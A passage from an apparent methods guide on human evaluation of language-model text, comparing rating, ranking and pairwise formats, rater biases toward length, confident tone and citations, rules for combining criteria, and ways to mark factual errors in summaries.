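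To test the method, 90 crowd workers each read stories for five prompts, written by people and by four sizes of the language model GPT-3. The team expected each larger model to beat the next smaller one, people to beat the smallest, and people and the largest to come out even. The direct question about systems produced all five expected results, while five-point ratings produced two. The ratings did not reliably separate the three largest models, and they placed human stories below those of the largest model. The low placement of human stories may not be an error, because the expectation came from earlier research, not from these readers. The tie between people and the largest model is also weak evidence, because it rests on a failure to find a difference. The direct question also produces no judgements of individual stories, so it cannot support conclusions about them.

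In their defence, ratings are at least meant to capture how strongly people prefer something, which the direct question does not measure, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue for measuring strength with an example of three prompts. One model wins two of them through slightly better style, and the other wins the third by correcting a dangerous medical error. Counting wins selects the wrong model. But they do not defend Likert scales, on which a 5 is not five times as good as a 1. Instead, they collected over 25,000 judgements from five people, who stated how much they would pay to get the better of two responses. The raters reported that this took 6 to 10% longer than a plain choice. The payments were hypothetical, so the amounts are only a rough measure. A simpler way to record strength is to divide each choice into "better"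 and "much better".

### Which format gives steadier results

Two experiments on summaries compared ratings with rankings directly. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) studied faithfulness. Four systems each summarized 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 100 from XSum, a collection with one-sentence summaries. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged the summaries for each group of five articles, either scoring every summary from 1 to 5 or picking the most and least faithful of each article's four.

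Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, used a similar design to evaluate coherence and repetition, which raters can judge without reading the article. They used 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, each with five summaries, four written by systems and one by a person. In each task, sixty workers either scored the summaries from 1 to 7 or ranked all five without ties.

Both teams measured agreement on single summaries with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They used split-half reliability to measure how stable the systems' average scores were.

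| Criterion and texts | Format | Alpha | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, CNN/DailyMail | Rating, 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| | Best-worst | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| Faithfulness, XSum | Rating, 1 to 5 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| | Best-worst | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Coherence, CNN/DailyMail | Rating, 1 to 7 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| | Full ranking | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition, CNN/DailyMail | Rating, 1 to 7 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
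| | Full ranking | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Comparison was clearly better than rating for faithfulness on CNN/DailyMail and for coherence, but worse for repetition. The two teams' explanations seem to conflict. Both teams observed that most summaries got high scores: a 4 or 5 for faithfulness on CNN/DailyMail in Tang and colleagues' study, and the top score for repetition in Steen and Markert's. Tang and colleagues suggest that best-worst scaling helped by forcing workers to distinguish between these summaries, while Steen and Markert suggest that ranking did harm for the same reason. Some of Steen and Markert's workers complained that the summaries were hard to rank because almost none contained repetition.

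Both explanations can be right if the equal scores had different causes. Two summaries that both score 4 for faithfulness may still differ in ways a direct comparison would reveal, but two summaries with no repetition are equal on that criterion. The formats also differed, since raters pick only the best and worst items in best-worst scaling but order every item in a full ranking. A pilot with a tie option can show which case applies. If raters call most pairs equal on a criterion, forcing them to rank will add noise.

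The faithfulness figures need some caution because split-half reliability here is a correlation over only four systems. Their average ratings on CNN/DailyMail all fell between 3.86 and 4.02, so small changes could reorder them. Reliable results can also be wrong, since workers who all prefer the smoothest summary would agree about "faithfulness" without checking a fact. Tang and colleagues found that reliability on CNN/DailyMail rose from 0.88 to 0.92 when workers also scored, on three levels, how far apart the best and worst summaries were. Extending the rating scale to ten points raised the ratings' reliability there only from 0.46 to 0.51.

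*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways for professional translators to evaluate systems of similar quality. For each passage, the same three people used all three methods. They marked and classified the errors in one translation at a time, did the same with two translations side by side, and chose between two translations on a five-point scale from "much better" on one side to "much better" on the other.

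| | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Choice, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Alpha, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

The simple choice produced only slightly more agreement than marking errors one translation at a time, but it cost about a third less, by the team's estimate. It also gave the same order for nine of the ten pairs of systems, and its result for the tenth was not significant. The largest benefit of the side-by-side view was consistency. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it in the same place in both 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time when they saw them together. For English to German, the figures were 45% and 79%. Some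 of this gain may come from experience, since the translators did the separate marking in 2023 and the rest in 2024. Still, the finding is a good reason to show outputs together when raters have to look for errors.

### Laying out the screen

Raters should not know which system wrote which output. Even when the names are hidden, raters can recognize a system by its typical greeting, heading style or way of citing sources. The designer should remove such marks and show every output in the same font, width and layout. Formatting such as headings and bullet points should stay only if it is part of what the study compares, as when a product's users will see it too.

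The order of the outputs should be random, and each system should appear equally often in each position. If raters pick the left-hand text 55% of the time when two texts are equally good, a system that is always on the left gets a ten-point lead from its position alone. Swapping the sides cancels this bias on average. Recording the position of every output lets the team check for the bias afterwards.

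*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test of screens showing several outputs at once, found that an output's position mattered little. Professional translators marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations by nine systems and one human translator, and scored each translation from 0 to 100. They saw one to four translations at a time.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per passage | Gap between two raters, in points | Gap between one rater's two scores, in points |
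|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three outputs side by side. This took 31% less time than showing one and produced the highest agreement between raters, although individual raters were most consistent with themselves at four. When asked for the most they could handle, three translators said three, two said two and one said four. The passages were 10 to 120 words long, so the number for full reports is probably lower. In Song and colleagues' side-by-side settings, agreement was highest for the shortest passages.

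The other texts on the screen also affect a score. In *Contrastive ESA*, a translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one appeared beside it. That drop is small, but it is close to the 0.6-point gap between the two best systems when three translations were on screen. When there are too many systems for one screen, the groups should vary at random so that no system always appears beside the strongest one.

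Whether to offer a tie depends on what a tie would mean, but a reasonable default is to offer one and explain when to use it. Without the option, raters have to invent a difference between equal texts, as the workers who ranked summaries for repetition did, although hurried raters can use it to avoid hard decisions. *MindTailor* (2026) cites results from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which people agreed about 63% of the time when ties counted as an answer and 81% when they did not. The second figure leaves out every item that either person called a tie, so it describes the easier items and does not show that removing the option improves judgement.

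Even small changes to the screen are worth piloting. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) worked with six trained raters who had spent six months picking the best of five summaries. They interviewed the raters and built a new interface with more readable text and a tool that highlighted a chosen word wherever it occurred in the article and the summaries. The task also changed, from picking the best summary to ranking as many of the top summaries as the raters wished. With 500 documents on each interface, average chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.59 to 0.46.

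Because the task and the interface changed together, the experiment cannot show which caused the fall in agreement. Unfamiliarity probably contributed, as agreement recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 judgements. All six raters praised the highlighting tool in their written feedback, but one never used it, and Gooding and colleagues suspect that employees feel obliged to approve of a new tool. Logs of what raters do are therefore more informative than their opinions. In the logs, agreement was also related to how often raters changed their first choice, so those changes can help identify difficult items.

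### Matching the format to the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable format | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two systems | Pairwise comparison with a tie and "much better" | Simple, and records some strength of preference |
| Order three to five systems with short outputs | Full ranking with ties, or best-worst scaling | One reading of the source text settles most pairs |
| Find users' favourite among distinct systems | Best-of-several choice | Quick, and close to a real choice |
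| Compare long reports | Pairwise comparison | Raters have only two texts to remember |
| Decide whether outputs are good enough to use | Rating with a description for each score | Comparisons show only relative quality |
| Judge a criterion on which most outputs are flawless | Rating or error count | A forced order would be arbitrary |
| Test an automatic score on single outputs | Ratings of several outputs side by side | Gives every output its own value, with more consistent marking |

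A study can also combine two formats. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts compare and rate 150 Chinese paintings. The experts agreed more closely on the order of the paintings when it came from comparisons (0.80, where 1 is complete agreement) than when it came from ratings (0.70), but only the ratings placed the paintings on a common scale of quality. Each expert made 612 comparisons per criterion but only 50 ratings. For text, a combination that takes much less work is to have raters choose the best output and then say whether they would use it as it stands.

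## One overall choice or a judgement on each criterion

A rater who picks the best of several texts has to weigh their qualities against one another, and the choice doesn't reveal how. Suppose output A is more accurate and output B reads better. Two raters can agree on both points and still choose differently, because one of them cares more about accuracy. If q_k(A) is the quality of output A on criterion k, and w_k is the importance a rater gives to that criterion, the rater prefers A when

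Σ w_k · q_k(A) > Σ w_k · q_k(B)

An overall choice records only which text the rater preferred, so a win rate of 60% may mean that every rater finds A slightly better or that 60% of raters share a taste that favours A. The formula is a simplification, since raters may overlook a quality entirely, especially one that takes work to check.

### What drives overall choices

Hu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *DecipherPref*, tried to recover the weights from choices that OpenAI had collected. They took 5,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and described each summary by a set of features, using word counts for some and the language model GPT-4 for others. When raters preferred one summary, a statistical model counted each of its features as beating each feature of the other summary, except for features that both shared. The model gives every feature a strength p, and feature i beats feature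 j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j).

| Feature of the summary | Strength |
|---|---|
| Serves the same purpose as the post | 0.0742 |
| Clear | 0.0591 |
| Written in the style of the post | 0.0499 |
| Fluent | 0.0428 |
| No statements unsupported by the post | 0.0377 |
| Among the longest quarter | 0.0335 |
| Among the shortest quarter | 0.0139 |
| Three or more statements off the main point | 0.0100 |
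| Three or more unsupported statements | 0.0067 |

By the formula, having no unsupported statements beats having three or more 85% of the time but loses to serving the same purpose as the post 66% of the time. Having a single unsupported statement was not among the ten strongest or ten weakest features. These raters penalised summaries with many unsupported statements, but a single one made little difference. Length and broad coverage of the source mattered more for news articles than for Reddit posts.

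The strengths measure only imperfectly how much raters valued each feature, because the features tend to occur together. Fluent, clear summaries also had fewer unsupported statements, and short ones covered less of the post. When a clear and accurate summary wins, the estimated strength of both features rises, even if the rater noticed only one. GPT-4 also made labelling mistakes. In a manual check, its labels were right 89% of the time for unsupported statements and 83% for off-topic ones.

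In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers score 900 outputs from 1 to 5 on whatever they considered important, and a different group mark whether each output contained any of ten kinds of error. The outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by four models and by people. A regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors about the world lowered it much less, as did statements that misrepresented the request. Bad grammar and harmful content were too rare to have a measurable effect.

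The small effect of factual errors could mean that raters did not mind them or did not notice them. The second explanation is likely, because workers in the error group were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and those giving overall scores were not. The difference matters to a designer because raters who don't notice errors need help with checking, while those who don't mind them have different priorities.

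### A confident tone

Tone also affects people's judgements of factual accuracy, so asking about accuracy directly does not solve the problem. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write cautiously or assertively. Crowd workers marked the errors, and the three researchers carefully marked a subset of 300 outputs to estimate the true error rate. The figures exclude refusals.

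| Tone | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Request misrepresented, crowd | Request misrepresented, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The assertive texts were the least accurate by the researchers' count but the most accurate by the crowd workers' marks. The crowd workers marked errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious texts, but at less than a tenth of that rate in assertive texts.

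The researchers' subset contained only about 60 outputs for each tone, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to two or three texts. The gap between the crowd and the researchers is much too large to be explained by so few texts. Part of it may come from how the team combined the answers. Four workers judged each output and the team used the most common answer, so an error that only one worker noticed did not count.

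Overall scores also correlated with assertiveness (0.68). The correlation doesn't show which caused which, since good answers may sound more confident. But a designer comparing an assertive system with a cautious one should expect tone to favour the assertive one, and should have someone look up at least a sample of the facts.

As in *SummEval*, raters' general impressions seem to have affected their judgements on specific criteria. Hosking and colleagues paired some requests with answers to other requests as an attention check. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though being off topic does not make a statement false.

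### Length, formatting and citations

Recent studies agree that longer texts tend to win, but they differ on how large the advantage is. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest advantage for longer responses. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing answers to questions about scientific literature, reports a log-odds coefficient of 0.141 for length. It quotes 0.25 for Chatbot Arena, where people compare general chatbots, and 0.33 for Search Arena, where the chatbots search the web. If two answers are otherwise equal, being one unit longer on the study's length scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 54%, 56% and 58%, respectively.

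*SciArena* interprets its lower figure as a sign of less biased, more reliable votes. That may be right, but extra length may simply be less useful in answers about scientific papers. A preference for longer answers is a bias only if the extra text adds nothing, and *JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how hard this is to establish. Its designers had a model write outputs at several levels of quality, and the better output was longer in 99.3% of pairs. People picked the better one 66.9% of the time, which could reflect good judgement, a taste for length or both. The designers then generated new outputs to reverse the difference in length and collected 300 more judgements from 12 people. These judgements still could not separate the two explanations, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and rewriting a text to a set length can change its quality.

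Statistical adjustment has the same limitation, because controlling for length can remove a real advantage in completeness. For this reason, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on the French platform Compar:IA, first analyses the number of headings, lists, bold text, code blocks and emoji in each response, and adds length only in a second analysis. A study that adjusts its win rates should report them before and after the adjustment.

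Citations can make a text look reliable whether or not they support it. In *Search Arena* (2025), users preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) helped almost as much as supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Readers of scientific answers seem more careful. In *SciArena*, supporting citations helped an answer and irrelevant ones counted against it. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analysed votes from SciArena and ResearchQA, another collection of research questions. People preferred more diverse citations but fewer in total, and in ResearchQA they also penalized answers whose citations did not match the reference list. The platforms differ in users and questions, so either could explain the contrast.

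Length can follow the same rule as formatting and vary only if it is part of what the study compares. Otherwise, the simplest control is to give every system the same length limit.

### Experts ranking research reports

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, collected overall rankings and separate judgements from the same experts. The team, from the Allen Institute for AI, wanted to validate a benchmark in which a language model scores research reports on computer science questions. The benchmark measures four things:

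- coverage, the share of necessary points that the report includes
- relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question
- citation precision, the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to
- citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support

The overall score is the plain average of the four.

Five experts, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree, read three reports on each of 200 questions. The reports came from six systems. The experts awarded gold, silver and bronze medals based on their own idea of quality, with ties allowed. Each set of three took 45 to 50 minutes. The rankings gave 600 pairwise judgements, and two experts judged every pair.

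The two experts agreed on 55.0% of the pairs when a tie from one and a winner from the other counted as a disagreement. Hwang and colleagues also report 82.9% agreement, which they attribute to giving these cases half credit. The two figures are inconsistent, because half credit for every disagreement would raise 55.0% to only 77.5%. Full credit could produce 82.9%, in which case the experts chose opposite winners in about 17% of pairs. Agreement was higher for two systems of very different quality (73.1%) than for the two best systems (55.3%).

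The Kendall correlation between the benchmark's scores and the experts' rankings was 0.40 at system level and 0.25 at item level. Where the experts agreed with each other, the figures rose to 0.60 and 0.36. One system, Elicit, caused much of the mismatch, since it ranked second on the benchmark but fifth with the experts. Without Elicit, the system-level correlation was 0.70. The team had put all reports into the same format so that style would not favour any system, and it suspects that this made Elicit's reports look worse than usual.

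#### What changed when experts judged each criterion

In a smaller study, the experts flagged irrelevant passages, scored coverage from 1 to 5 and checked the citations for five to eight central claims in each report. They then awarded medals as before. This took 90 minutes for three reports, about twice as long as awarding medals alone.

Hwang and colleagues did this at two levels of expertise. Near-experts chose questions close to their own field, which gave 60 pairs. Deep experts wrote their own questions on topics they knew intimately, which gave 75. The table shows how often the benchmark's score agreed on the winner, or on a tie, with the experts' overall ranking and with their judgement on the matching criterion.

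| Benchmark score | Near-experts, overall ranking | Near-experts, same criterion | Deep experts, overall ranking | Deep experts, same criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

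Comparing the benchmark's scores with the experts' judgements on each criterion, instead of their overall rankings, changed the result most for coverage. The coverage score agreed with the experts' coverage judgements more often than not, but it looks useless against their overall rankings. The overall ranking was the wrong test for it, because a report can cover more and still be worse. The result for citation precision hardly changed, perhaps because the experts already considered citations when they awarded medals, or because they and the benchmark had checked different claims.

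The experts also weighed the criteria differently. One expert's medals most closely followed their own scores for relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on citation recall and relevance. Some of the disagreement over medals therefore comes from different priorities, which more training in the definitions would not remove.

#### What deeper expertise changed

The benchmark's average score correlated less with the medals given by deep experts than with those given by near-experts (0.25 against 0.50 at the item level). Deep experts agreed with the benchmark more than near-experts did on relevance, by 11 points, but less on citation recall, by 10 points. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know the literature expect more evidence for a claim, and that a language model judges more like a general researcher than a specialist.

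Samples of 60 or 75 pairs are too small to establish this. Each percentage has a standard error of about six points, and more if judgements on the same question are related. The two settings also used different questions and differed in one of the six systems, and the deep-expert setting included a fifth person.

In a follow-up experiment, the team showed experts 151 passages on which they and the benchmark had disagreed about relevance, with the model's reasoning where it was available. Near-experts and deep experts both stood by their original answer only 15 to 17% of the time. Near-experts more often adopted the model's answer, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. This is a reason not to show raters a model's opinion before they have given their own, especially when they know the subject less well.

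### Human summaries against the models of early 2026

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five language models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The source texts were Chinese novels, scientific papers, sets of news articles, conference talks and EU laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 texts, three crowd workers saw all six summaries in random order, without knowing that a person had written one.

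The workers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. Faithfulness covered more than agreement with the source, because workers could check general knowledge elsewhere. A coherent summary was well organized, grammatical and easy to read, and a concise one had no padding or repetition. The workers also ranked the six summaries by overall quality, without ties.

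Human summaries won 66 to 90% of pairwise comparisons, depending on which model they were compared with. They scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than every model's summaries on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on coherence. They were also shorter than the models' summaries, so a preference for longer text cannot explain their wins. When the team had people write 120 new summaries that no model could have seen in training, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since the team collected its outputs between March and May 2026, so the size of the lead may have changed.

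#### Do overall choices reward fluency?

Earlier studies often found that people liked machine summaries as much as human ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to asking for an overall choice, which mixes fluency with content, so a fluent summary can win with too little content. Their own rankings fit this explanation poorly. If overall choices mainly rewarded fluency, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 should have beaten the human texts, but they lost.

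The order of the tasks may reconcile the two. Workers were told to score every criterion before ranking, so they had just thought about missing content and false claims. Hosking and colleagues found that such a checklist changes overall scores. The overall scores from their error-marking group followed the errors more closely than those from people who had never seen the list. Without the list, the model Falcon 40B came first with 3.79 and the human-written texts third with 3.62. With it, MPT 30B led with 3.77 and the human texts came last with 3.50. The differences are small and the groups consisted of different people, but the example shows that a checklist can change the apparent winner.

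The order of the tasks cannot be the whole explanation, because the workers in Soetedjo and colleagues' study also scored the criteria before ranking, and they put the human reference last. The quality of the human texts must also matter. CNN/DailyMail references are short highlights, while the collections used by Liu and colleagues include editors' synopses of novels and official summaries of laws. Rater selection may also have helped the human texts. Candidates' scores on 20 practice items had to be close to an expert's on every criterion, and only 167 of 787 candidates passed.

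Testing the explanation would require a second group of equally qualified people who only rank the summaries. If the human texts won less often in that group, scoring each criterion must have directed the first group's attention to content. Liu and colleagues had no such group, so their results are compatible with the explanation but don't confirm it.

Other studies can use the same design, in which one group gives an overall choice without seeing any criteria and another judges the texts on each criterion. If the budget allows only one group, asking for the overall choice first keeps it spontaneous but may influence the later scores. Asking for it last gives a more considered choice, but that choice will depend on which criteria the designer listed. Either way, the report should state the order.

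### Combining the criteria

When each criterion is scored separately, the designer needs a rule for deciding which output won. The usual rule is a *weighted average*, often with equal weights, as in the benchmark that Hwang and colleagues tested. With an average, a strength on one criterion can make up for a weakness on another, so excellent prose can outweigh a false statement.

A *fixed order of priority* prevents this. Evaluators choose by the most important criterion and use the next one only to break a tie. *Benchmarking Abstractive Summarisation* (Touileb, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2025) used such an order for summaries of Norwegian news. Volunteers saw an article with one human-written summary and one by a language model, and were asked to pick the better one by relevance first, then consistency with the article, then fluency. The researchers describe this as putting accuracy before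 style, but it also puts relevance before accuracy. If volunteers follow the order strictly, a summary with a false statement beats an accurate one with slightly less important content.

The volunteers preferred the human summary in 138 of 146 cases. This is weak evidence about the rule, because many of the machine summaries were so poor that the volunteers would have rejected them under almost any rule. Some copied the article, stopped in mid-sentence or repeated a sentence more than ten times. The volunteers also gave only a final choice, so the results cannot show whether they followed the order.

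A *minimum for accuracy* is another way to stop style from outweighing errors. Outputs below the minimum cannot win, and overall preference decides among the rest.

Three outputs with invented scores show how much depends on the rule:

| Output | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Fluency | First choices of 20 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

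Suppose also that 13 of the 20 raters prefer C to B when they compare only those two.

| Rule | Winner | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | A | 11 of 20 first choices |
| Equal weights | A | Average of 4.0, against 3.7 for B and C |
| Accuracy counts double | B | Average of 4.0, against 3.75 for A and C |
| Relevance, then accuracy, then fluency | C | Ties with A on relevance, then leads on accuracy |
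| Accuracy, then relevance, then fluency | B | Highest accuracy |
| Accuracy of at least 4, then preference | C | A is out, and C beats B by 13 to 7 |
| No combination | None | Each output is behind another on some criterion |

When the criteria are weighted, C beats A only if accuracy counts more than twice as much as fluency, and beats B only if relevance counts more than accuracy. A fixed order of priority is an extreme case of such weighting. With whole scores from 1 to 5, weights of 25 for relevance, 5 for accuracy and 1 for fluency always give the same result as the order of priority, because a one-point lead on relevance outweighs the largest possible deficit on the other two criteria combined.

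A weighted average gives the same system scores whether the designer combines the criteria on each item or first averages each criterion over all items. With the other rules, the two methods can give different results. Average scores are almost never exactly equal, so if the designer applies a fixed order to the averages, with relevance before accuracy, a relevance lead of 4.02 to 4.00 would decide the whole study and accuracy would not count. To avoid this, the designer can apply the order item by item or treat averages within a set margin as tied.

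A minimum applied to averages can hide serious failures. A system that scores 5 for accuracy on seven outputs and 1 on the eighth averages 4.5 and passes a minimum of 4. Applying the minimum to each output catches that failure. If no output for an item passes, the item should stay in the results and be recorded as one that no system handled acceptably, because dropping it would make the systems look better than they are.

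The choice of rule for combining scores on separate criteria depends on what happens to the text afterwards. Weights suit a publisher whose editors correct every draft, because the editors can fix an error, though it takes them time. A minimum score is safer for medical advice that goes straight to patients. In both cases the designer should set the weights or the minimum before seeing any scores.

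Research comparisons often need no combined winner. Liu and colleagues report each criterion separately, so readers can see that human summaries led on content while two models led on coherence. Without weights, one output is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. None of the three invented outputs meets that condition against any other, so a study that reported their scores without naming a winner would leave the choice to readers who know how they will use the text.

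## What counts as a factual error and how raters mark it

A minimum accuracy requirement works only if raters agree on what counts as an error. Before rating begins, the designer must decide what raters will check a summary against and how much text they will judge at a time. How the designer combines their marks matters just as much, because the same marks can make a summary look nearly perfect under one method and unacceptable under another.

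### The source text or the world

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), a set of guidelines for judging long summaries, defines factual errors by the source text alone. An error is a statement that contradicts the source, or one that the source does not state, strongly imply or logically entail. The instructions illustrate this with a passage about vitamin C that gives 1937 as the year of Albert Szent-Györgyi's Nobel Prize and lists foods containing the vitamin, but does not mention chicken or apples.

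| Sentence in a summary | Relation to the passage | Judged against the source | Judged against the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Albert Szent-Györgyi won the 1955 Nobel Prize" | Contradicted | Error | Error |
| "Chicken contains vitamin C" | Unsupported | Error | Error, unless evidence turns up |
| "Apple contains vitamin C" | Unsupported but true | Error | Correct |

A rater can show that a statement contradicts the source by citing one passage, but has to search the whole source before marking a statement unsupported. Checking whether a statement is true in the world requires a further search with no natural end, so the instructions need to specify which evidence counts.

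In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) checked biographies written by language models against English Wikipedia. To see what this missed, they took 30 statements about little-known people that were not supported by Wikipedia and searched the rest of the web. Three were true, including one about the title of a memoir. With so small a sample, the real share of such unsupported statements that are true could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

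The standard can also change which system scores higher. Liu and colleagues, whose raters preferred human summaries to those of five language models, also ran four automatic fact-checkers on the summaries. These split a summary into claims and calculate the share that the evidence supports. When the source text was the only evidence, human summaries led the model average by 0.063 to 0.065 on four of the five collections. On the fifth, which pairs research papers with news articles for general readers, human summaries scored 0.689 and the models averaged 0.741. When the checkers could also search the web, the human score on this collection rose to about the same level as on the others.

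Liu and colleagues conclude that the science writers had added accurate background that the papers left out. The recovery supports this, but the checkers accepted any claim supported by either the paper or the web, which is more lenient than checking every claim against real-world facts. The checkers also ran on GPT-5.4, one of the five competing models.

The source alone is the right standard when a summary is read in place of a document, such as a contract or meeting minutes. An explanation for lay readers needs a standard that allows true background information from outside the source. Raters can mark every statement the source does not support and then look up only those statements, which lets the designer report the error rate under each standard.

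### One score for the whole summary, or one per clause

To judge a whole summary, a rater reads the source and the summary, then gives the summary one score. For biomedical articles, Krishna and colleagues suggested spending 15 minutes on the article, 5 on each of three summaries and 5 on adjusting the scores, or 35 minutes in all. The method is quick, but the score does not show where the errors are.

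They tested an alternative that cuts each sentence at conjunctions and punctuation, mostly into clauses. Three raters judged whether the source supported each clause, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses. The table shows the average standard deviation of the raters' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

| Summaries | One score per summary | Share of supported clauses |
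|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, copying restricted | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The clause method gave much steadier scores. Part of the gain comes from averaging, which tends to cancel out random mistakes on single clauses. Different people also did the two tasks, and the whole-summary scores for the stories came from an earlier project. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, so the benefit of rating clauses is more precise scores and a record of where the errors are.

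On single clauses, chance-corrected agreement was 0.74 for the stories and 0.53 for the biomedical articles. All three raters gave the same answer for 82% of clauses in the stories and 74% in the biomedical articles, compared with the 25% expected from random answers.

In a separate test with planted errors, raters took a median of 41 seconds per clause. The first few clauses of a summary took nearly two minutes each, because the raters were still learning the source. At 41 seconds per clause, a 20-clause summary takes about 14 minutes.

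Giving each rater a random half of the clauses saves time. The resulting scores ranked summaries much as scores from the full set did (Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread between raters grew by 30 to 40%. This shortcut suits estimating average scores but not finding rare errors. If one of 20 clauses is wrong, a rater who sees ten of them has a 50% chance of not seeing the error.

### Sentences and types of error

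In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) had raters judge whole sentences. FRANK is their collection of 2,250 machine-written news summaries with errors marked. Three trained crowd workers saw each sentence highlighted within its summary, because some errors only show in context. They first decided whether the sentence was factual and, if it was not, chose one or more types of error.

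The paper explains the error types with a short text about vaccines. In that text, the FDA approves the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. Scientists had sequenced the virus's DNA before running trials, and they doubt a COVID-19 vaccine will be ready within the year.

| Type of error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The action or state | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine |
| Entity | Who or what is involved | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 |
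| Circumstance | Time, place or manner | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014 |
| Reference | A pronoun has the wrong antecedent or none | "They" doubt it will be ready, with no earlier mention of scientists |
| Link | The order or cause connecting two statements | Scientists ran trials, then sequenced the DNA |
| Out of article | Information that the source lacks | China has started trials |
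| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to check | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started" |

Pagnoni and colleagues found that workers agreed more on whether a sentence had an error than on the type of error. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.58 on whether there was an error and 0.39 on its type, which they calculated only for sentences that all three workers had marked as wrong. On whether there was an error, 91% of answers matched the majority, but with three workers and two possible answers, this figure cannot fall below 67%. A stronger result is that the majority verdict agreed closely with an expert's on 201 sentences (0.86). Agreement was lower in a pilot that scored whole summaries.

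Some error types overlap. Workers often confused wrong relations and wrong circumstances with information from outside the article, since a statement that misreports the source is also unsupported by it. A study that only needs to know which output is more accurate can skip the types or merge the rare ones. *FRSUM* (2022), a paper on making summaries more faithful, combined reference, link and grammar errors into one category for its human evaluation.

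A designer also has to decide how to combine the raters' answers. *TRUE* (2022), which converts several collections to yes-or-no labels, takes a majority vote on each sentence of a FRANK summary and accepts the summary if every sentence passes. This can hide disagreement. If three raters each flag a different sentence of a three-sentence summary, every sentence passes by two votes to one and the summary counts as faithful, although all three raters found an error in it. A vote on the whole summary would have rejected it unanimously. For *SummEval*, where experts scored whole summaries, *TRUE* is much stricter and accepts a summary only if all three experts gave it the top score for consistency.

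### Claim by claim

A sentence can be partly right. In biographies by the 2023 version of ChatGPT, Min and colleagues counted 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. They therefore had raters judge single claims, in these steps:

1. A language model splits the biography into short statements with one piece of information each.
2. A person corrects the list. In this study, people split 18% of the model's statements further and merged 34%.
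3. Another person, with experience in fact-checking, removes nothing but labels each statement as irrelevant to the request, supported by Wikipedia or not supported.
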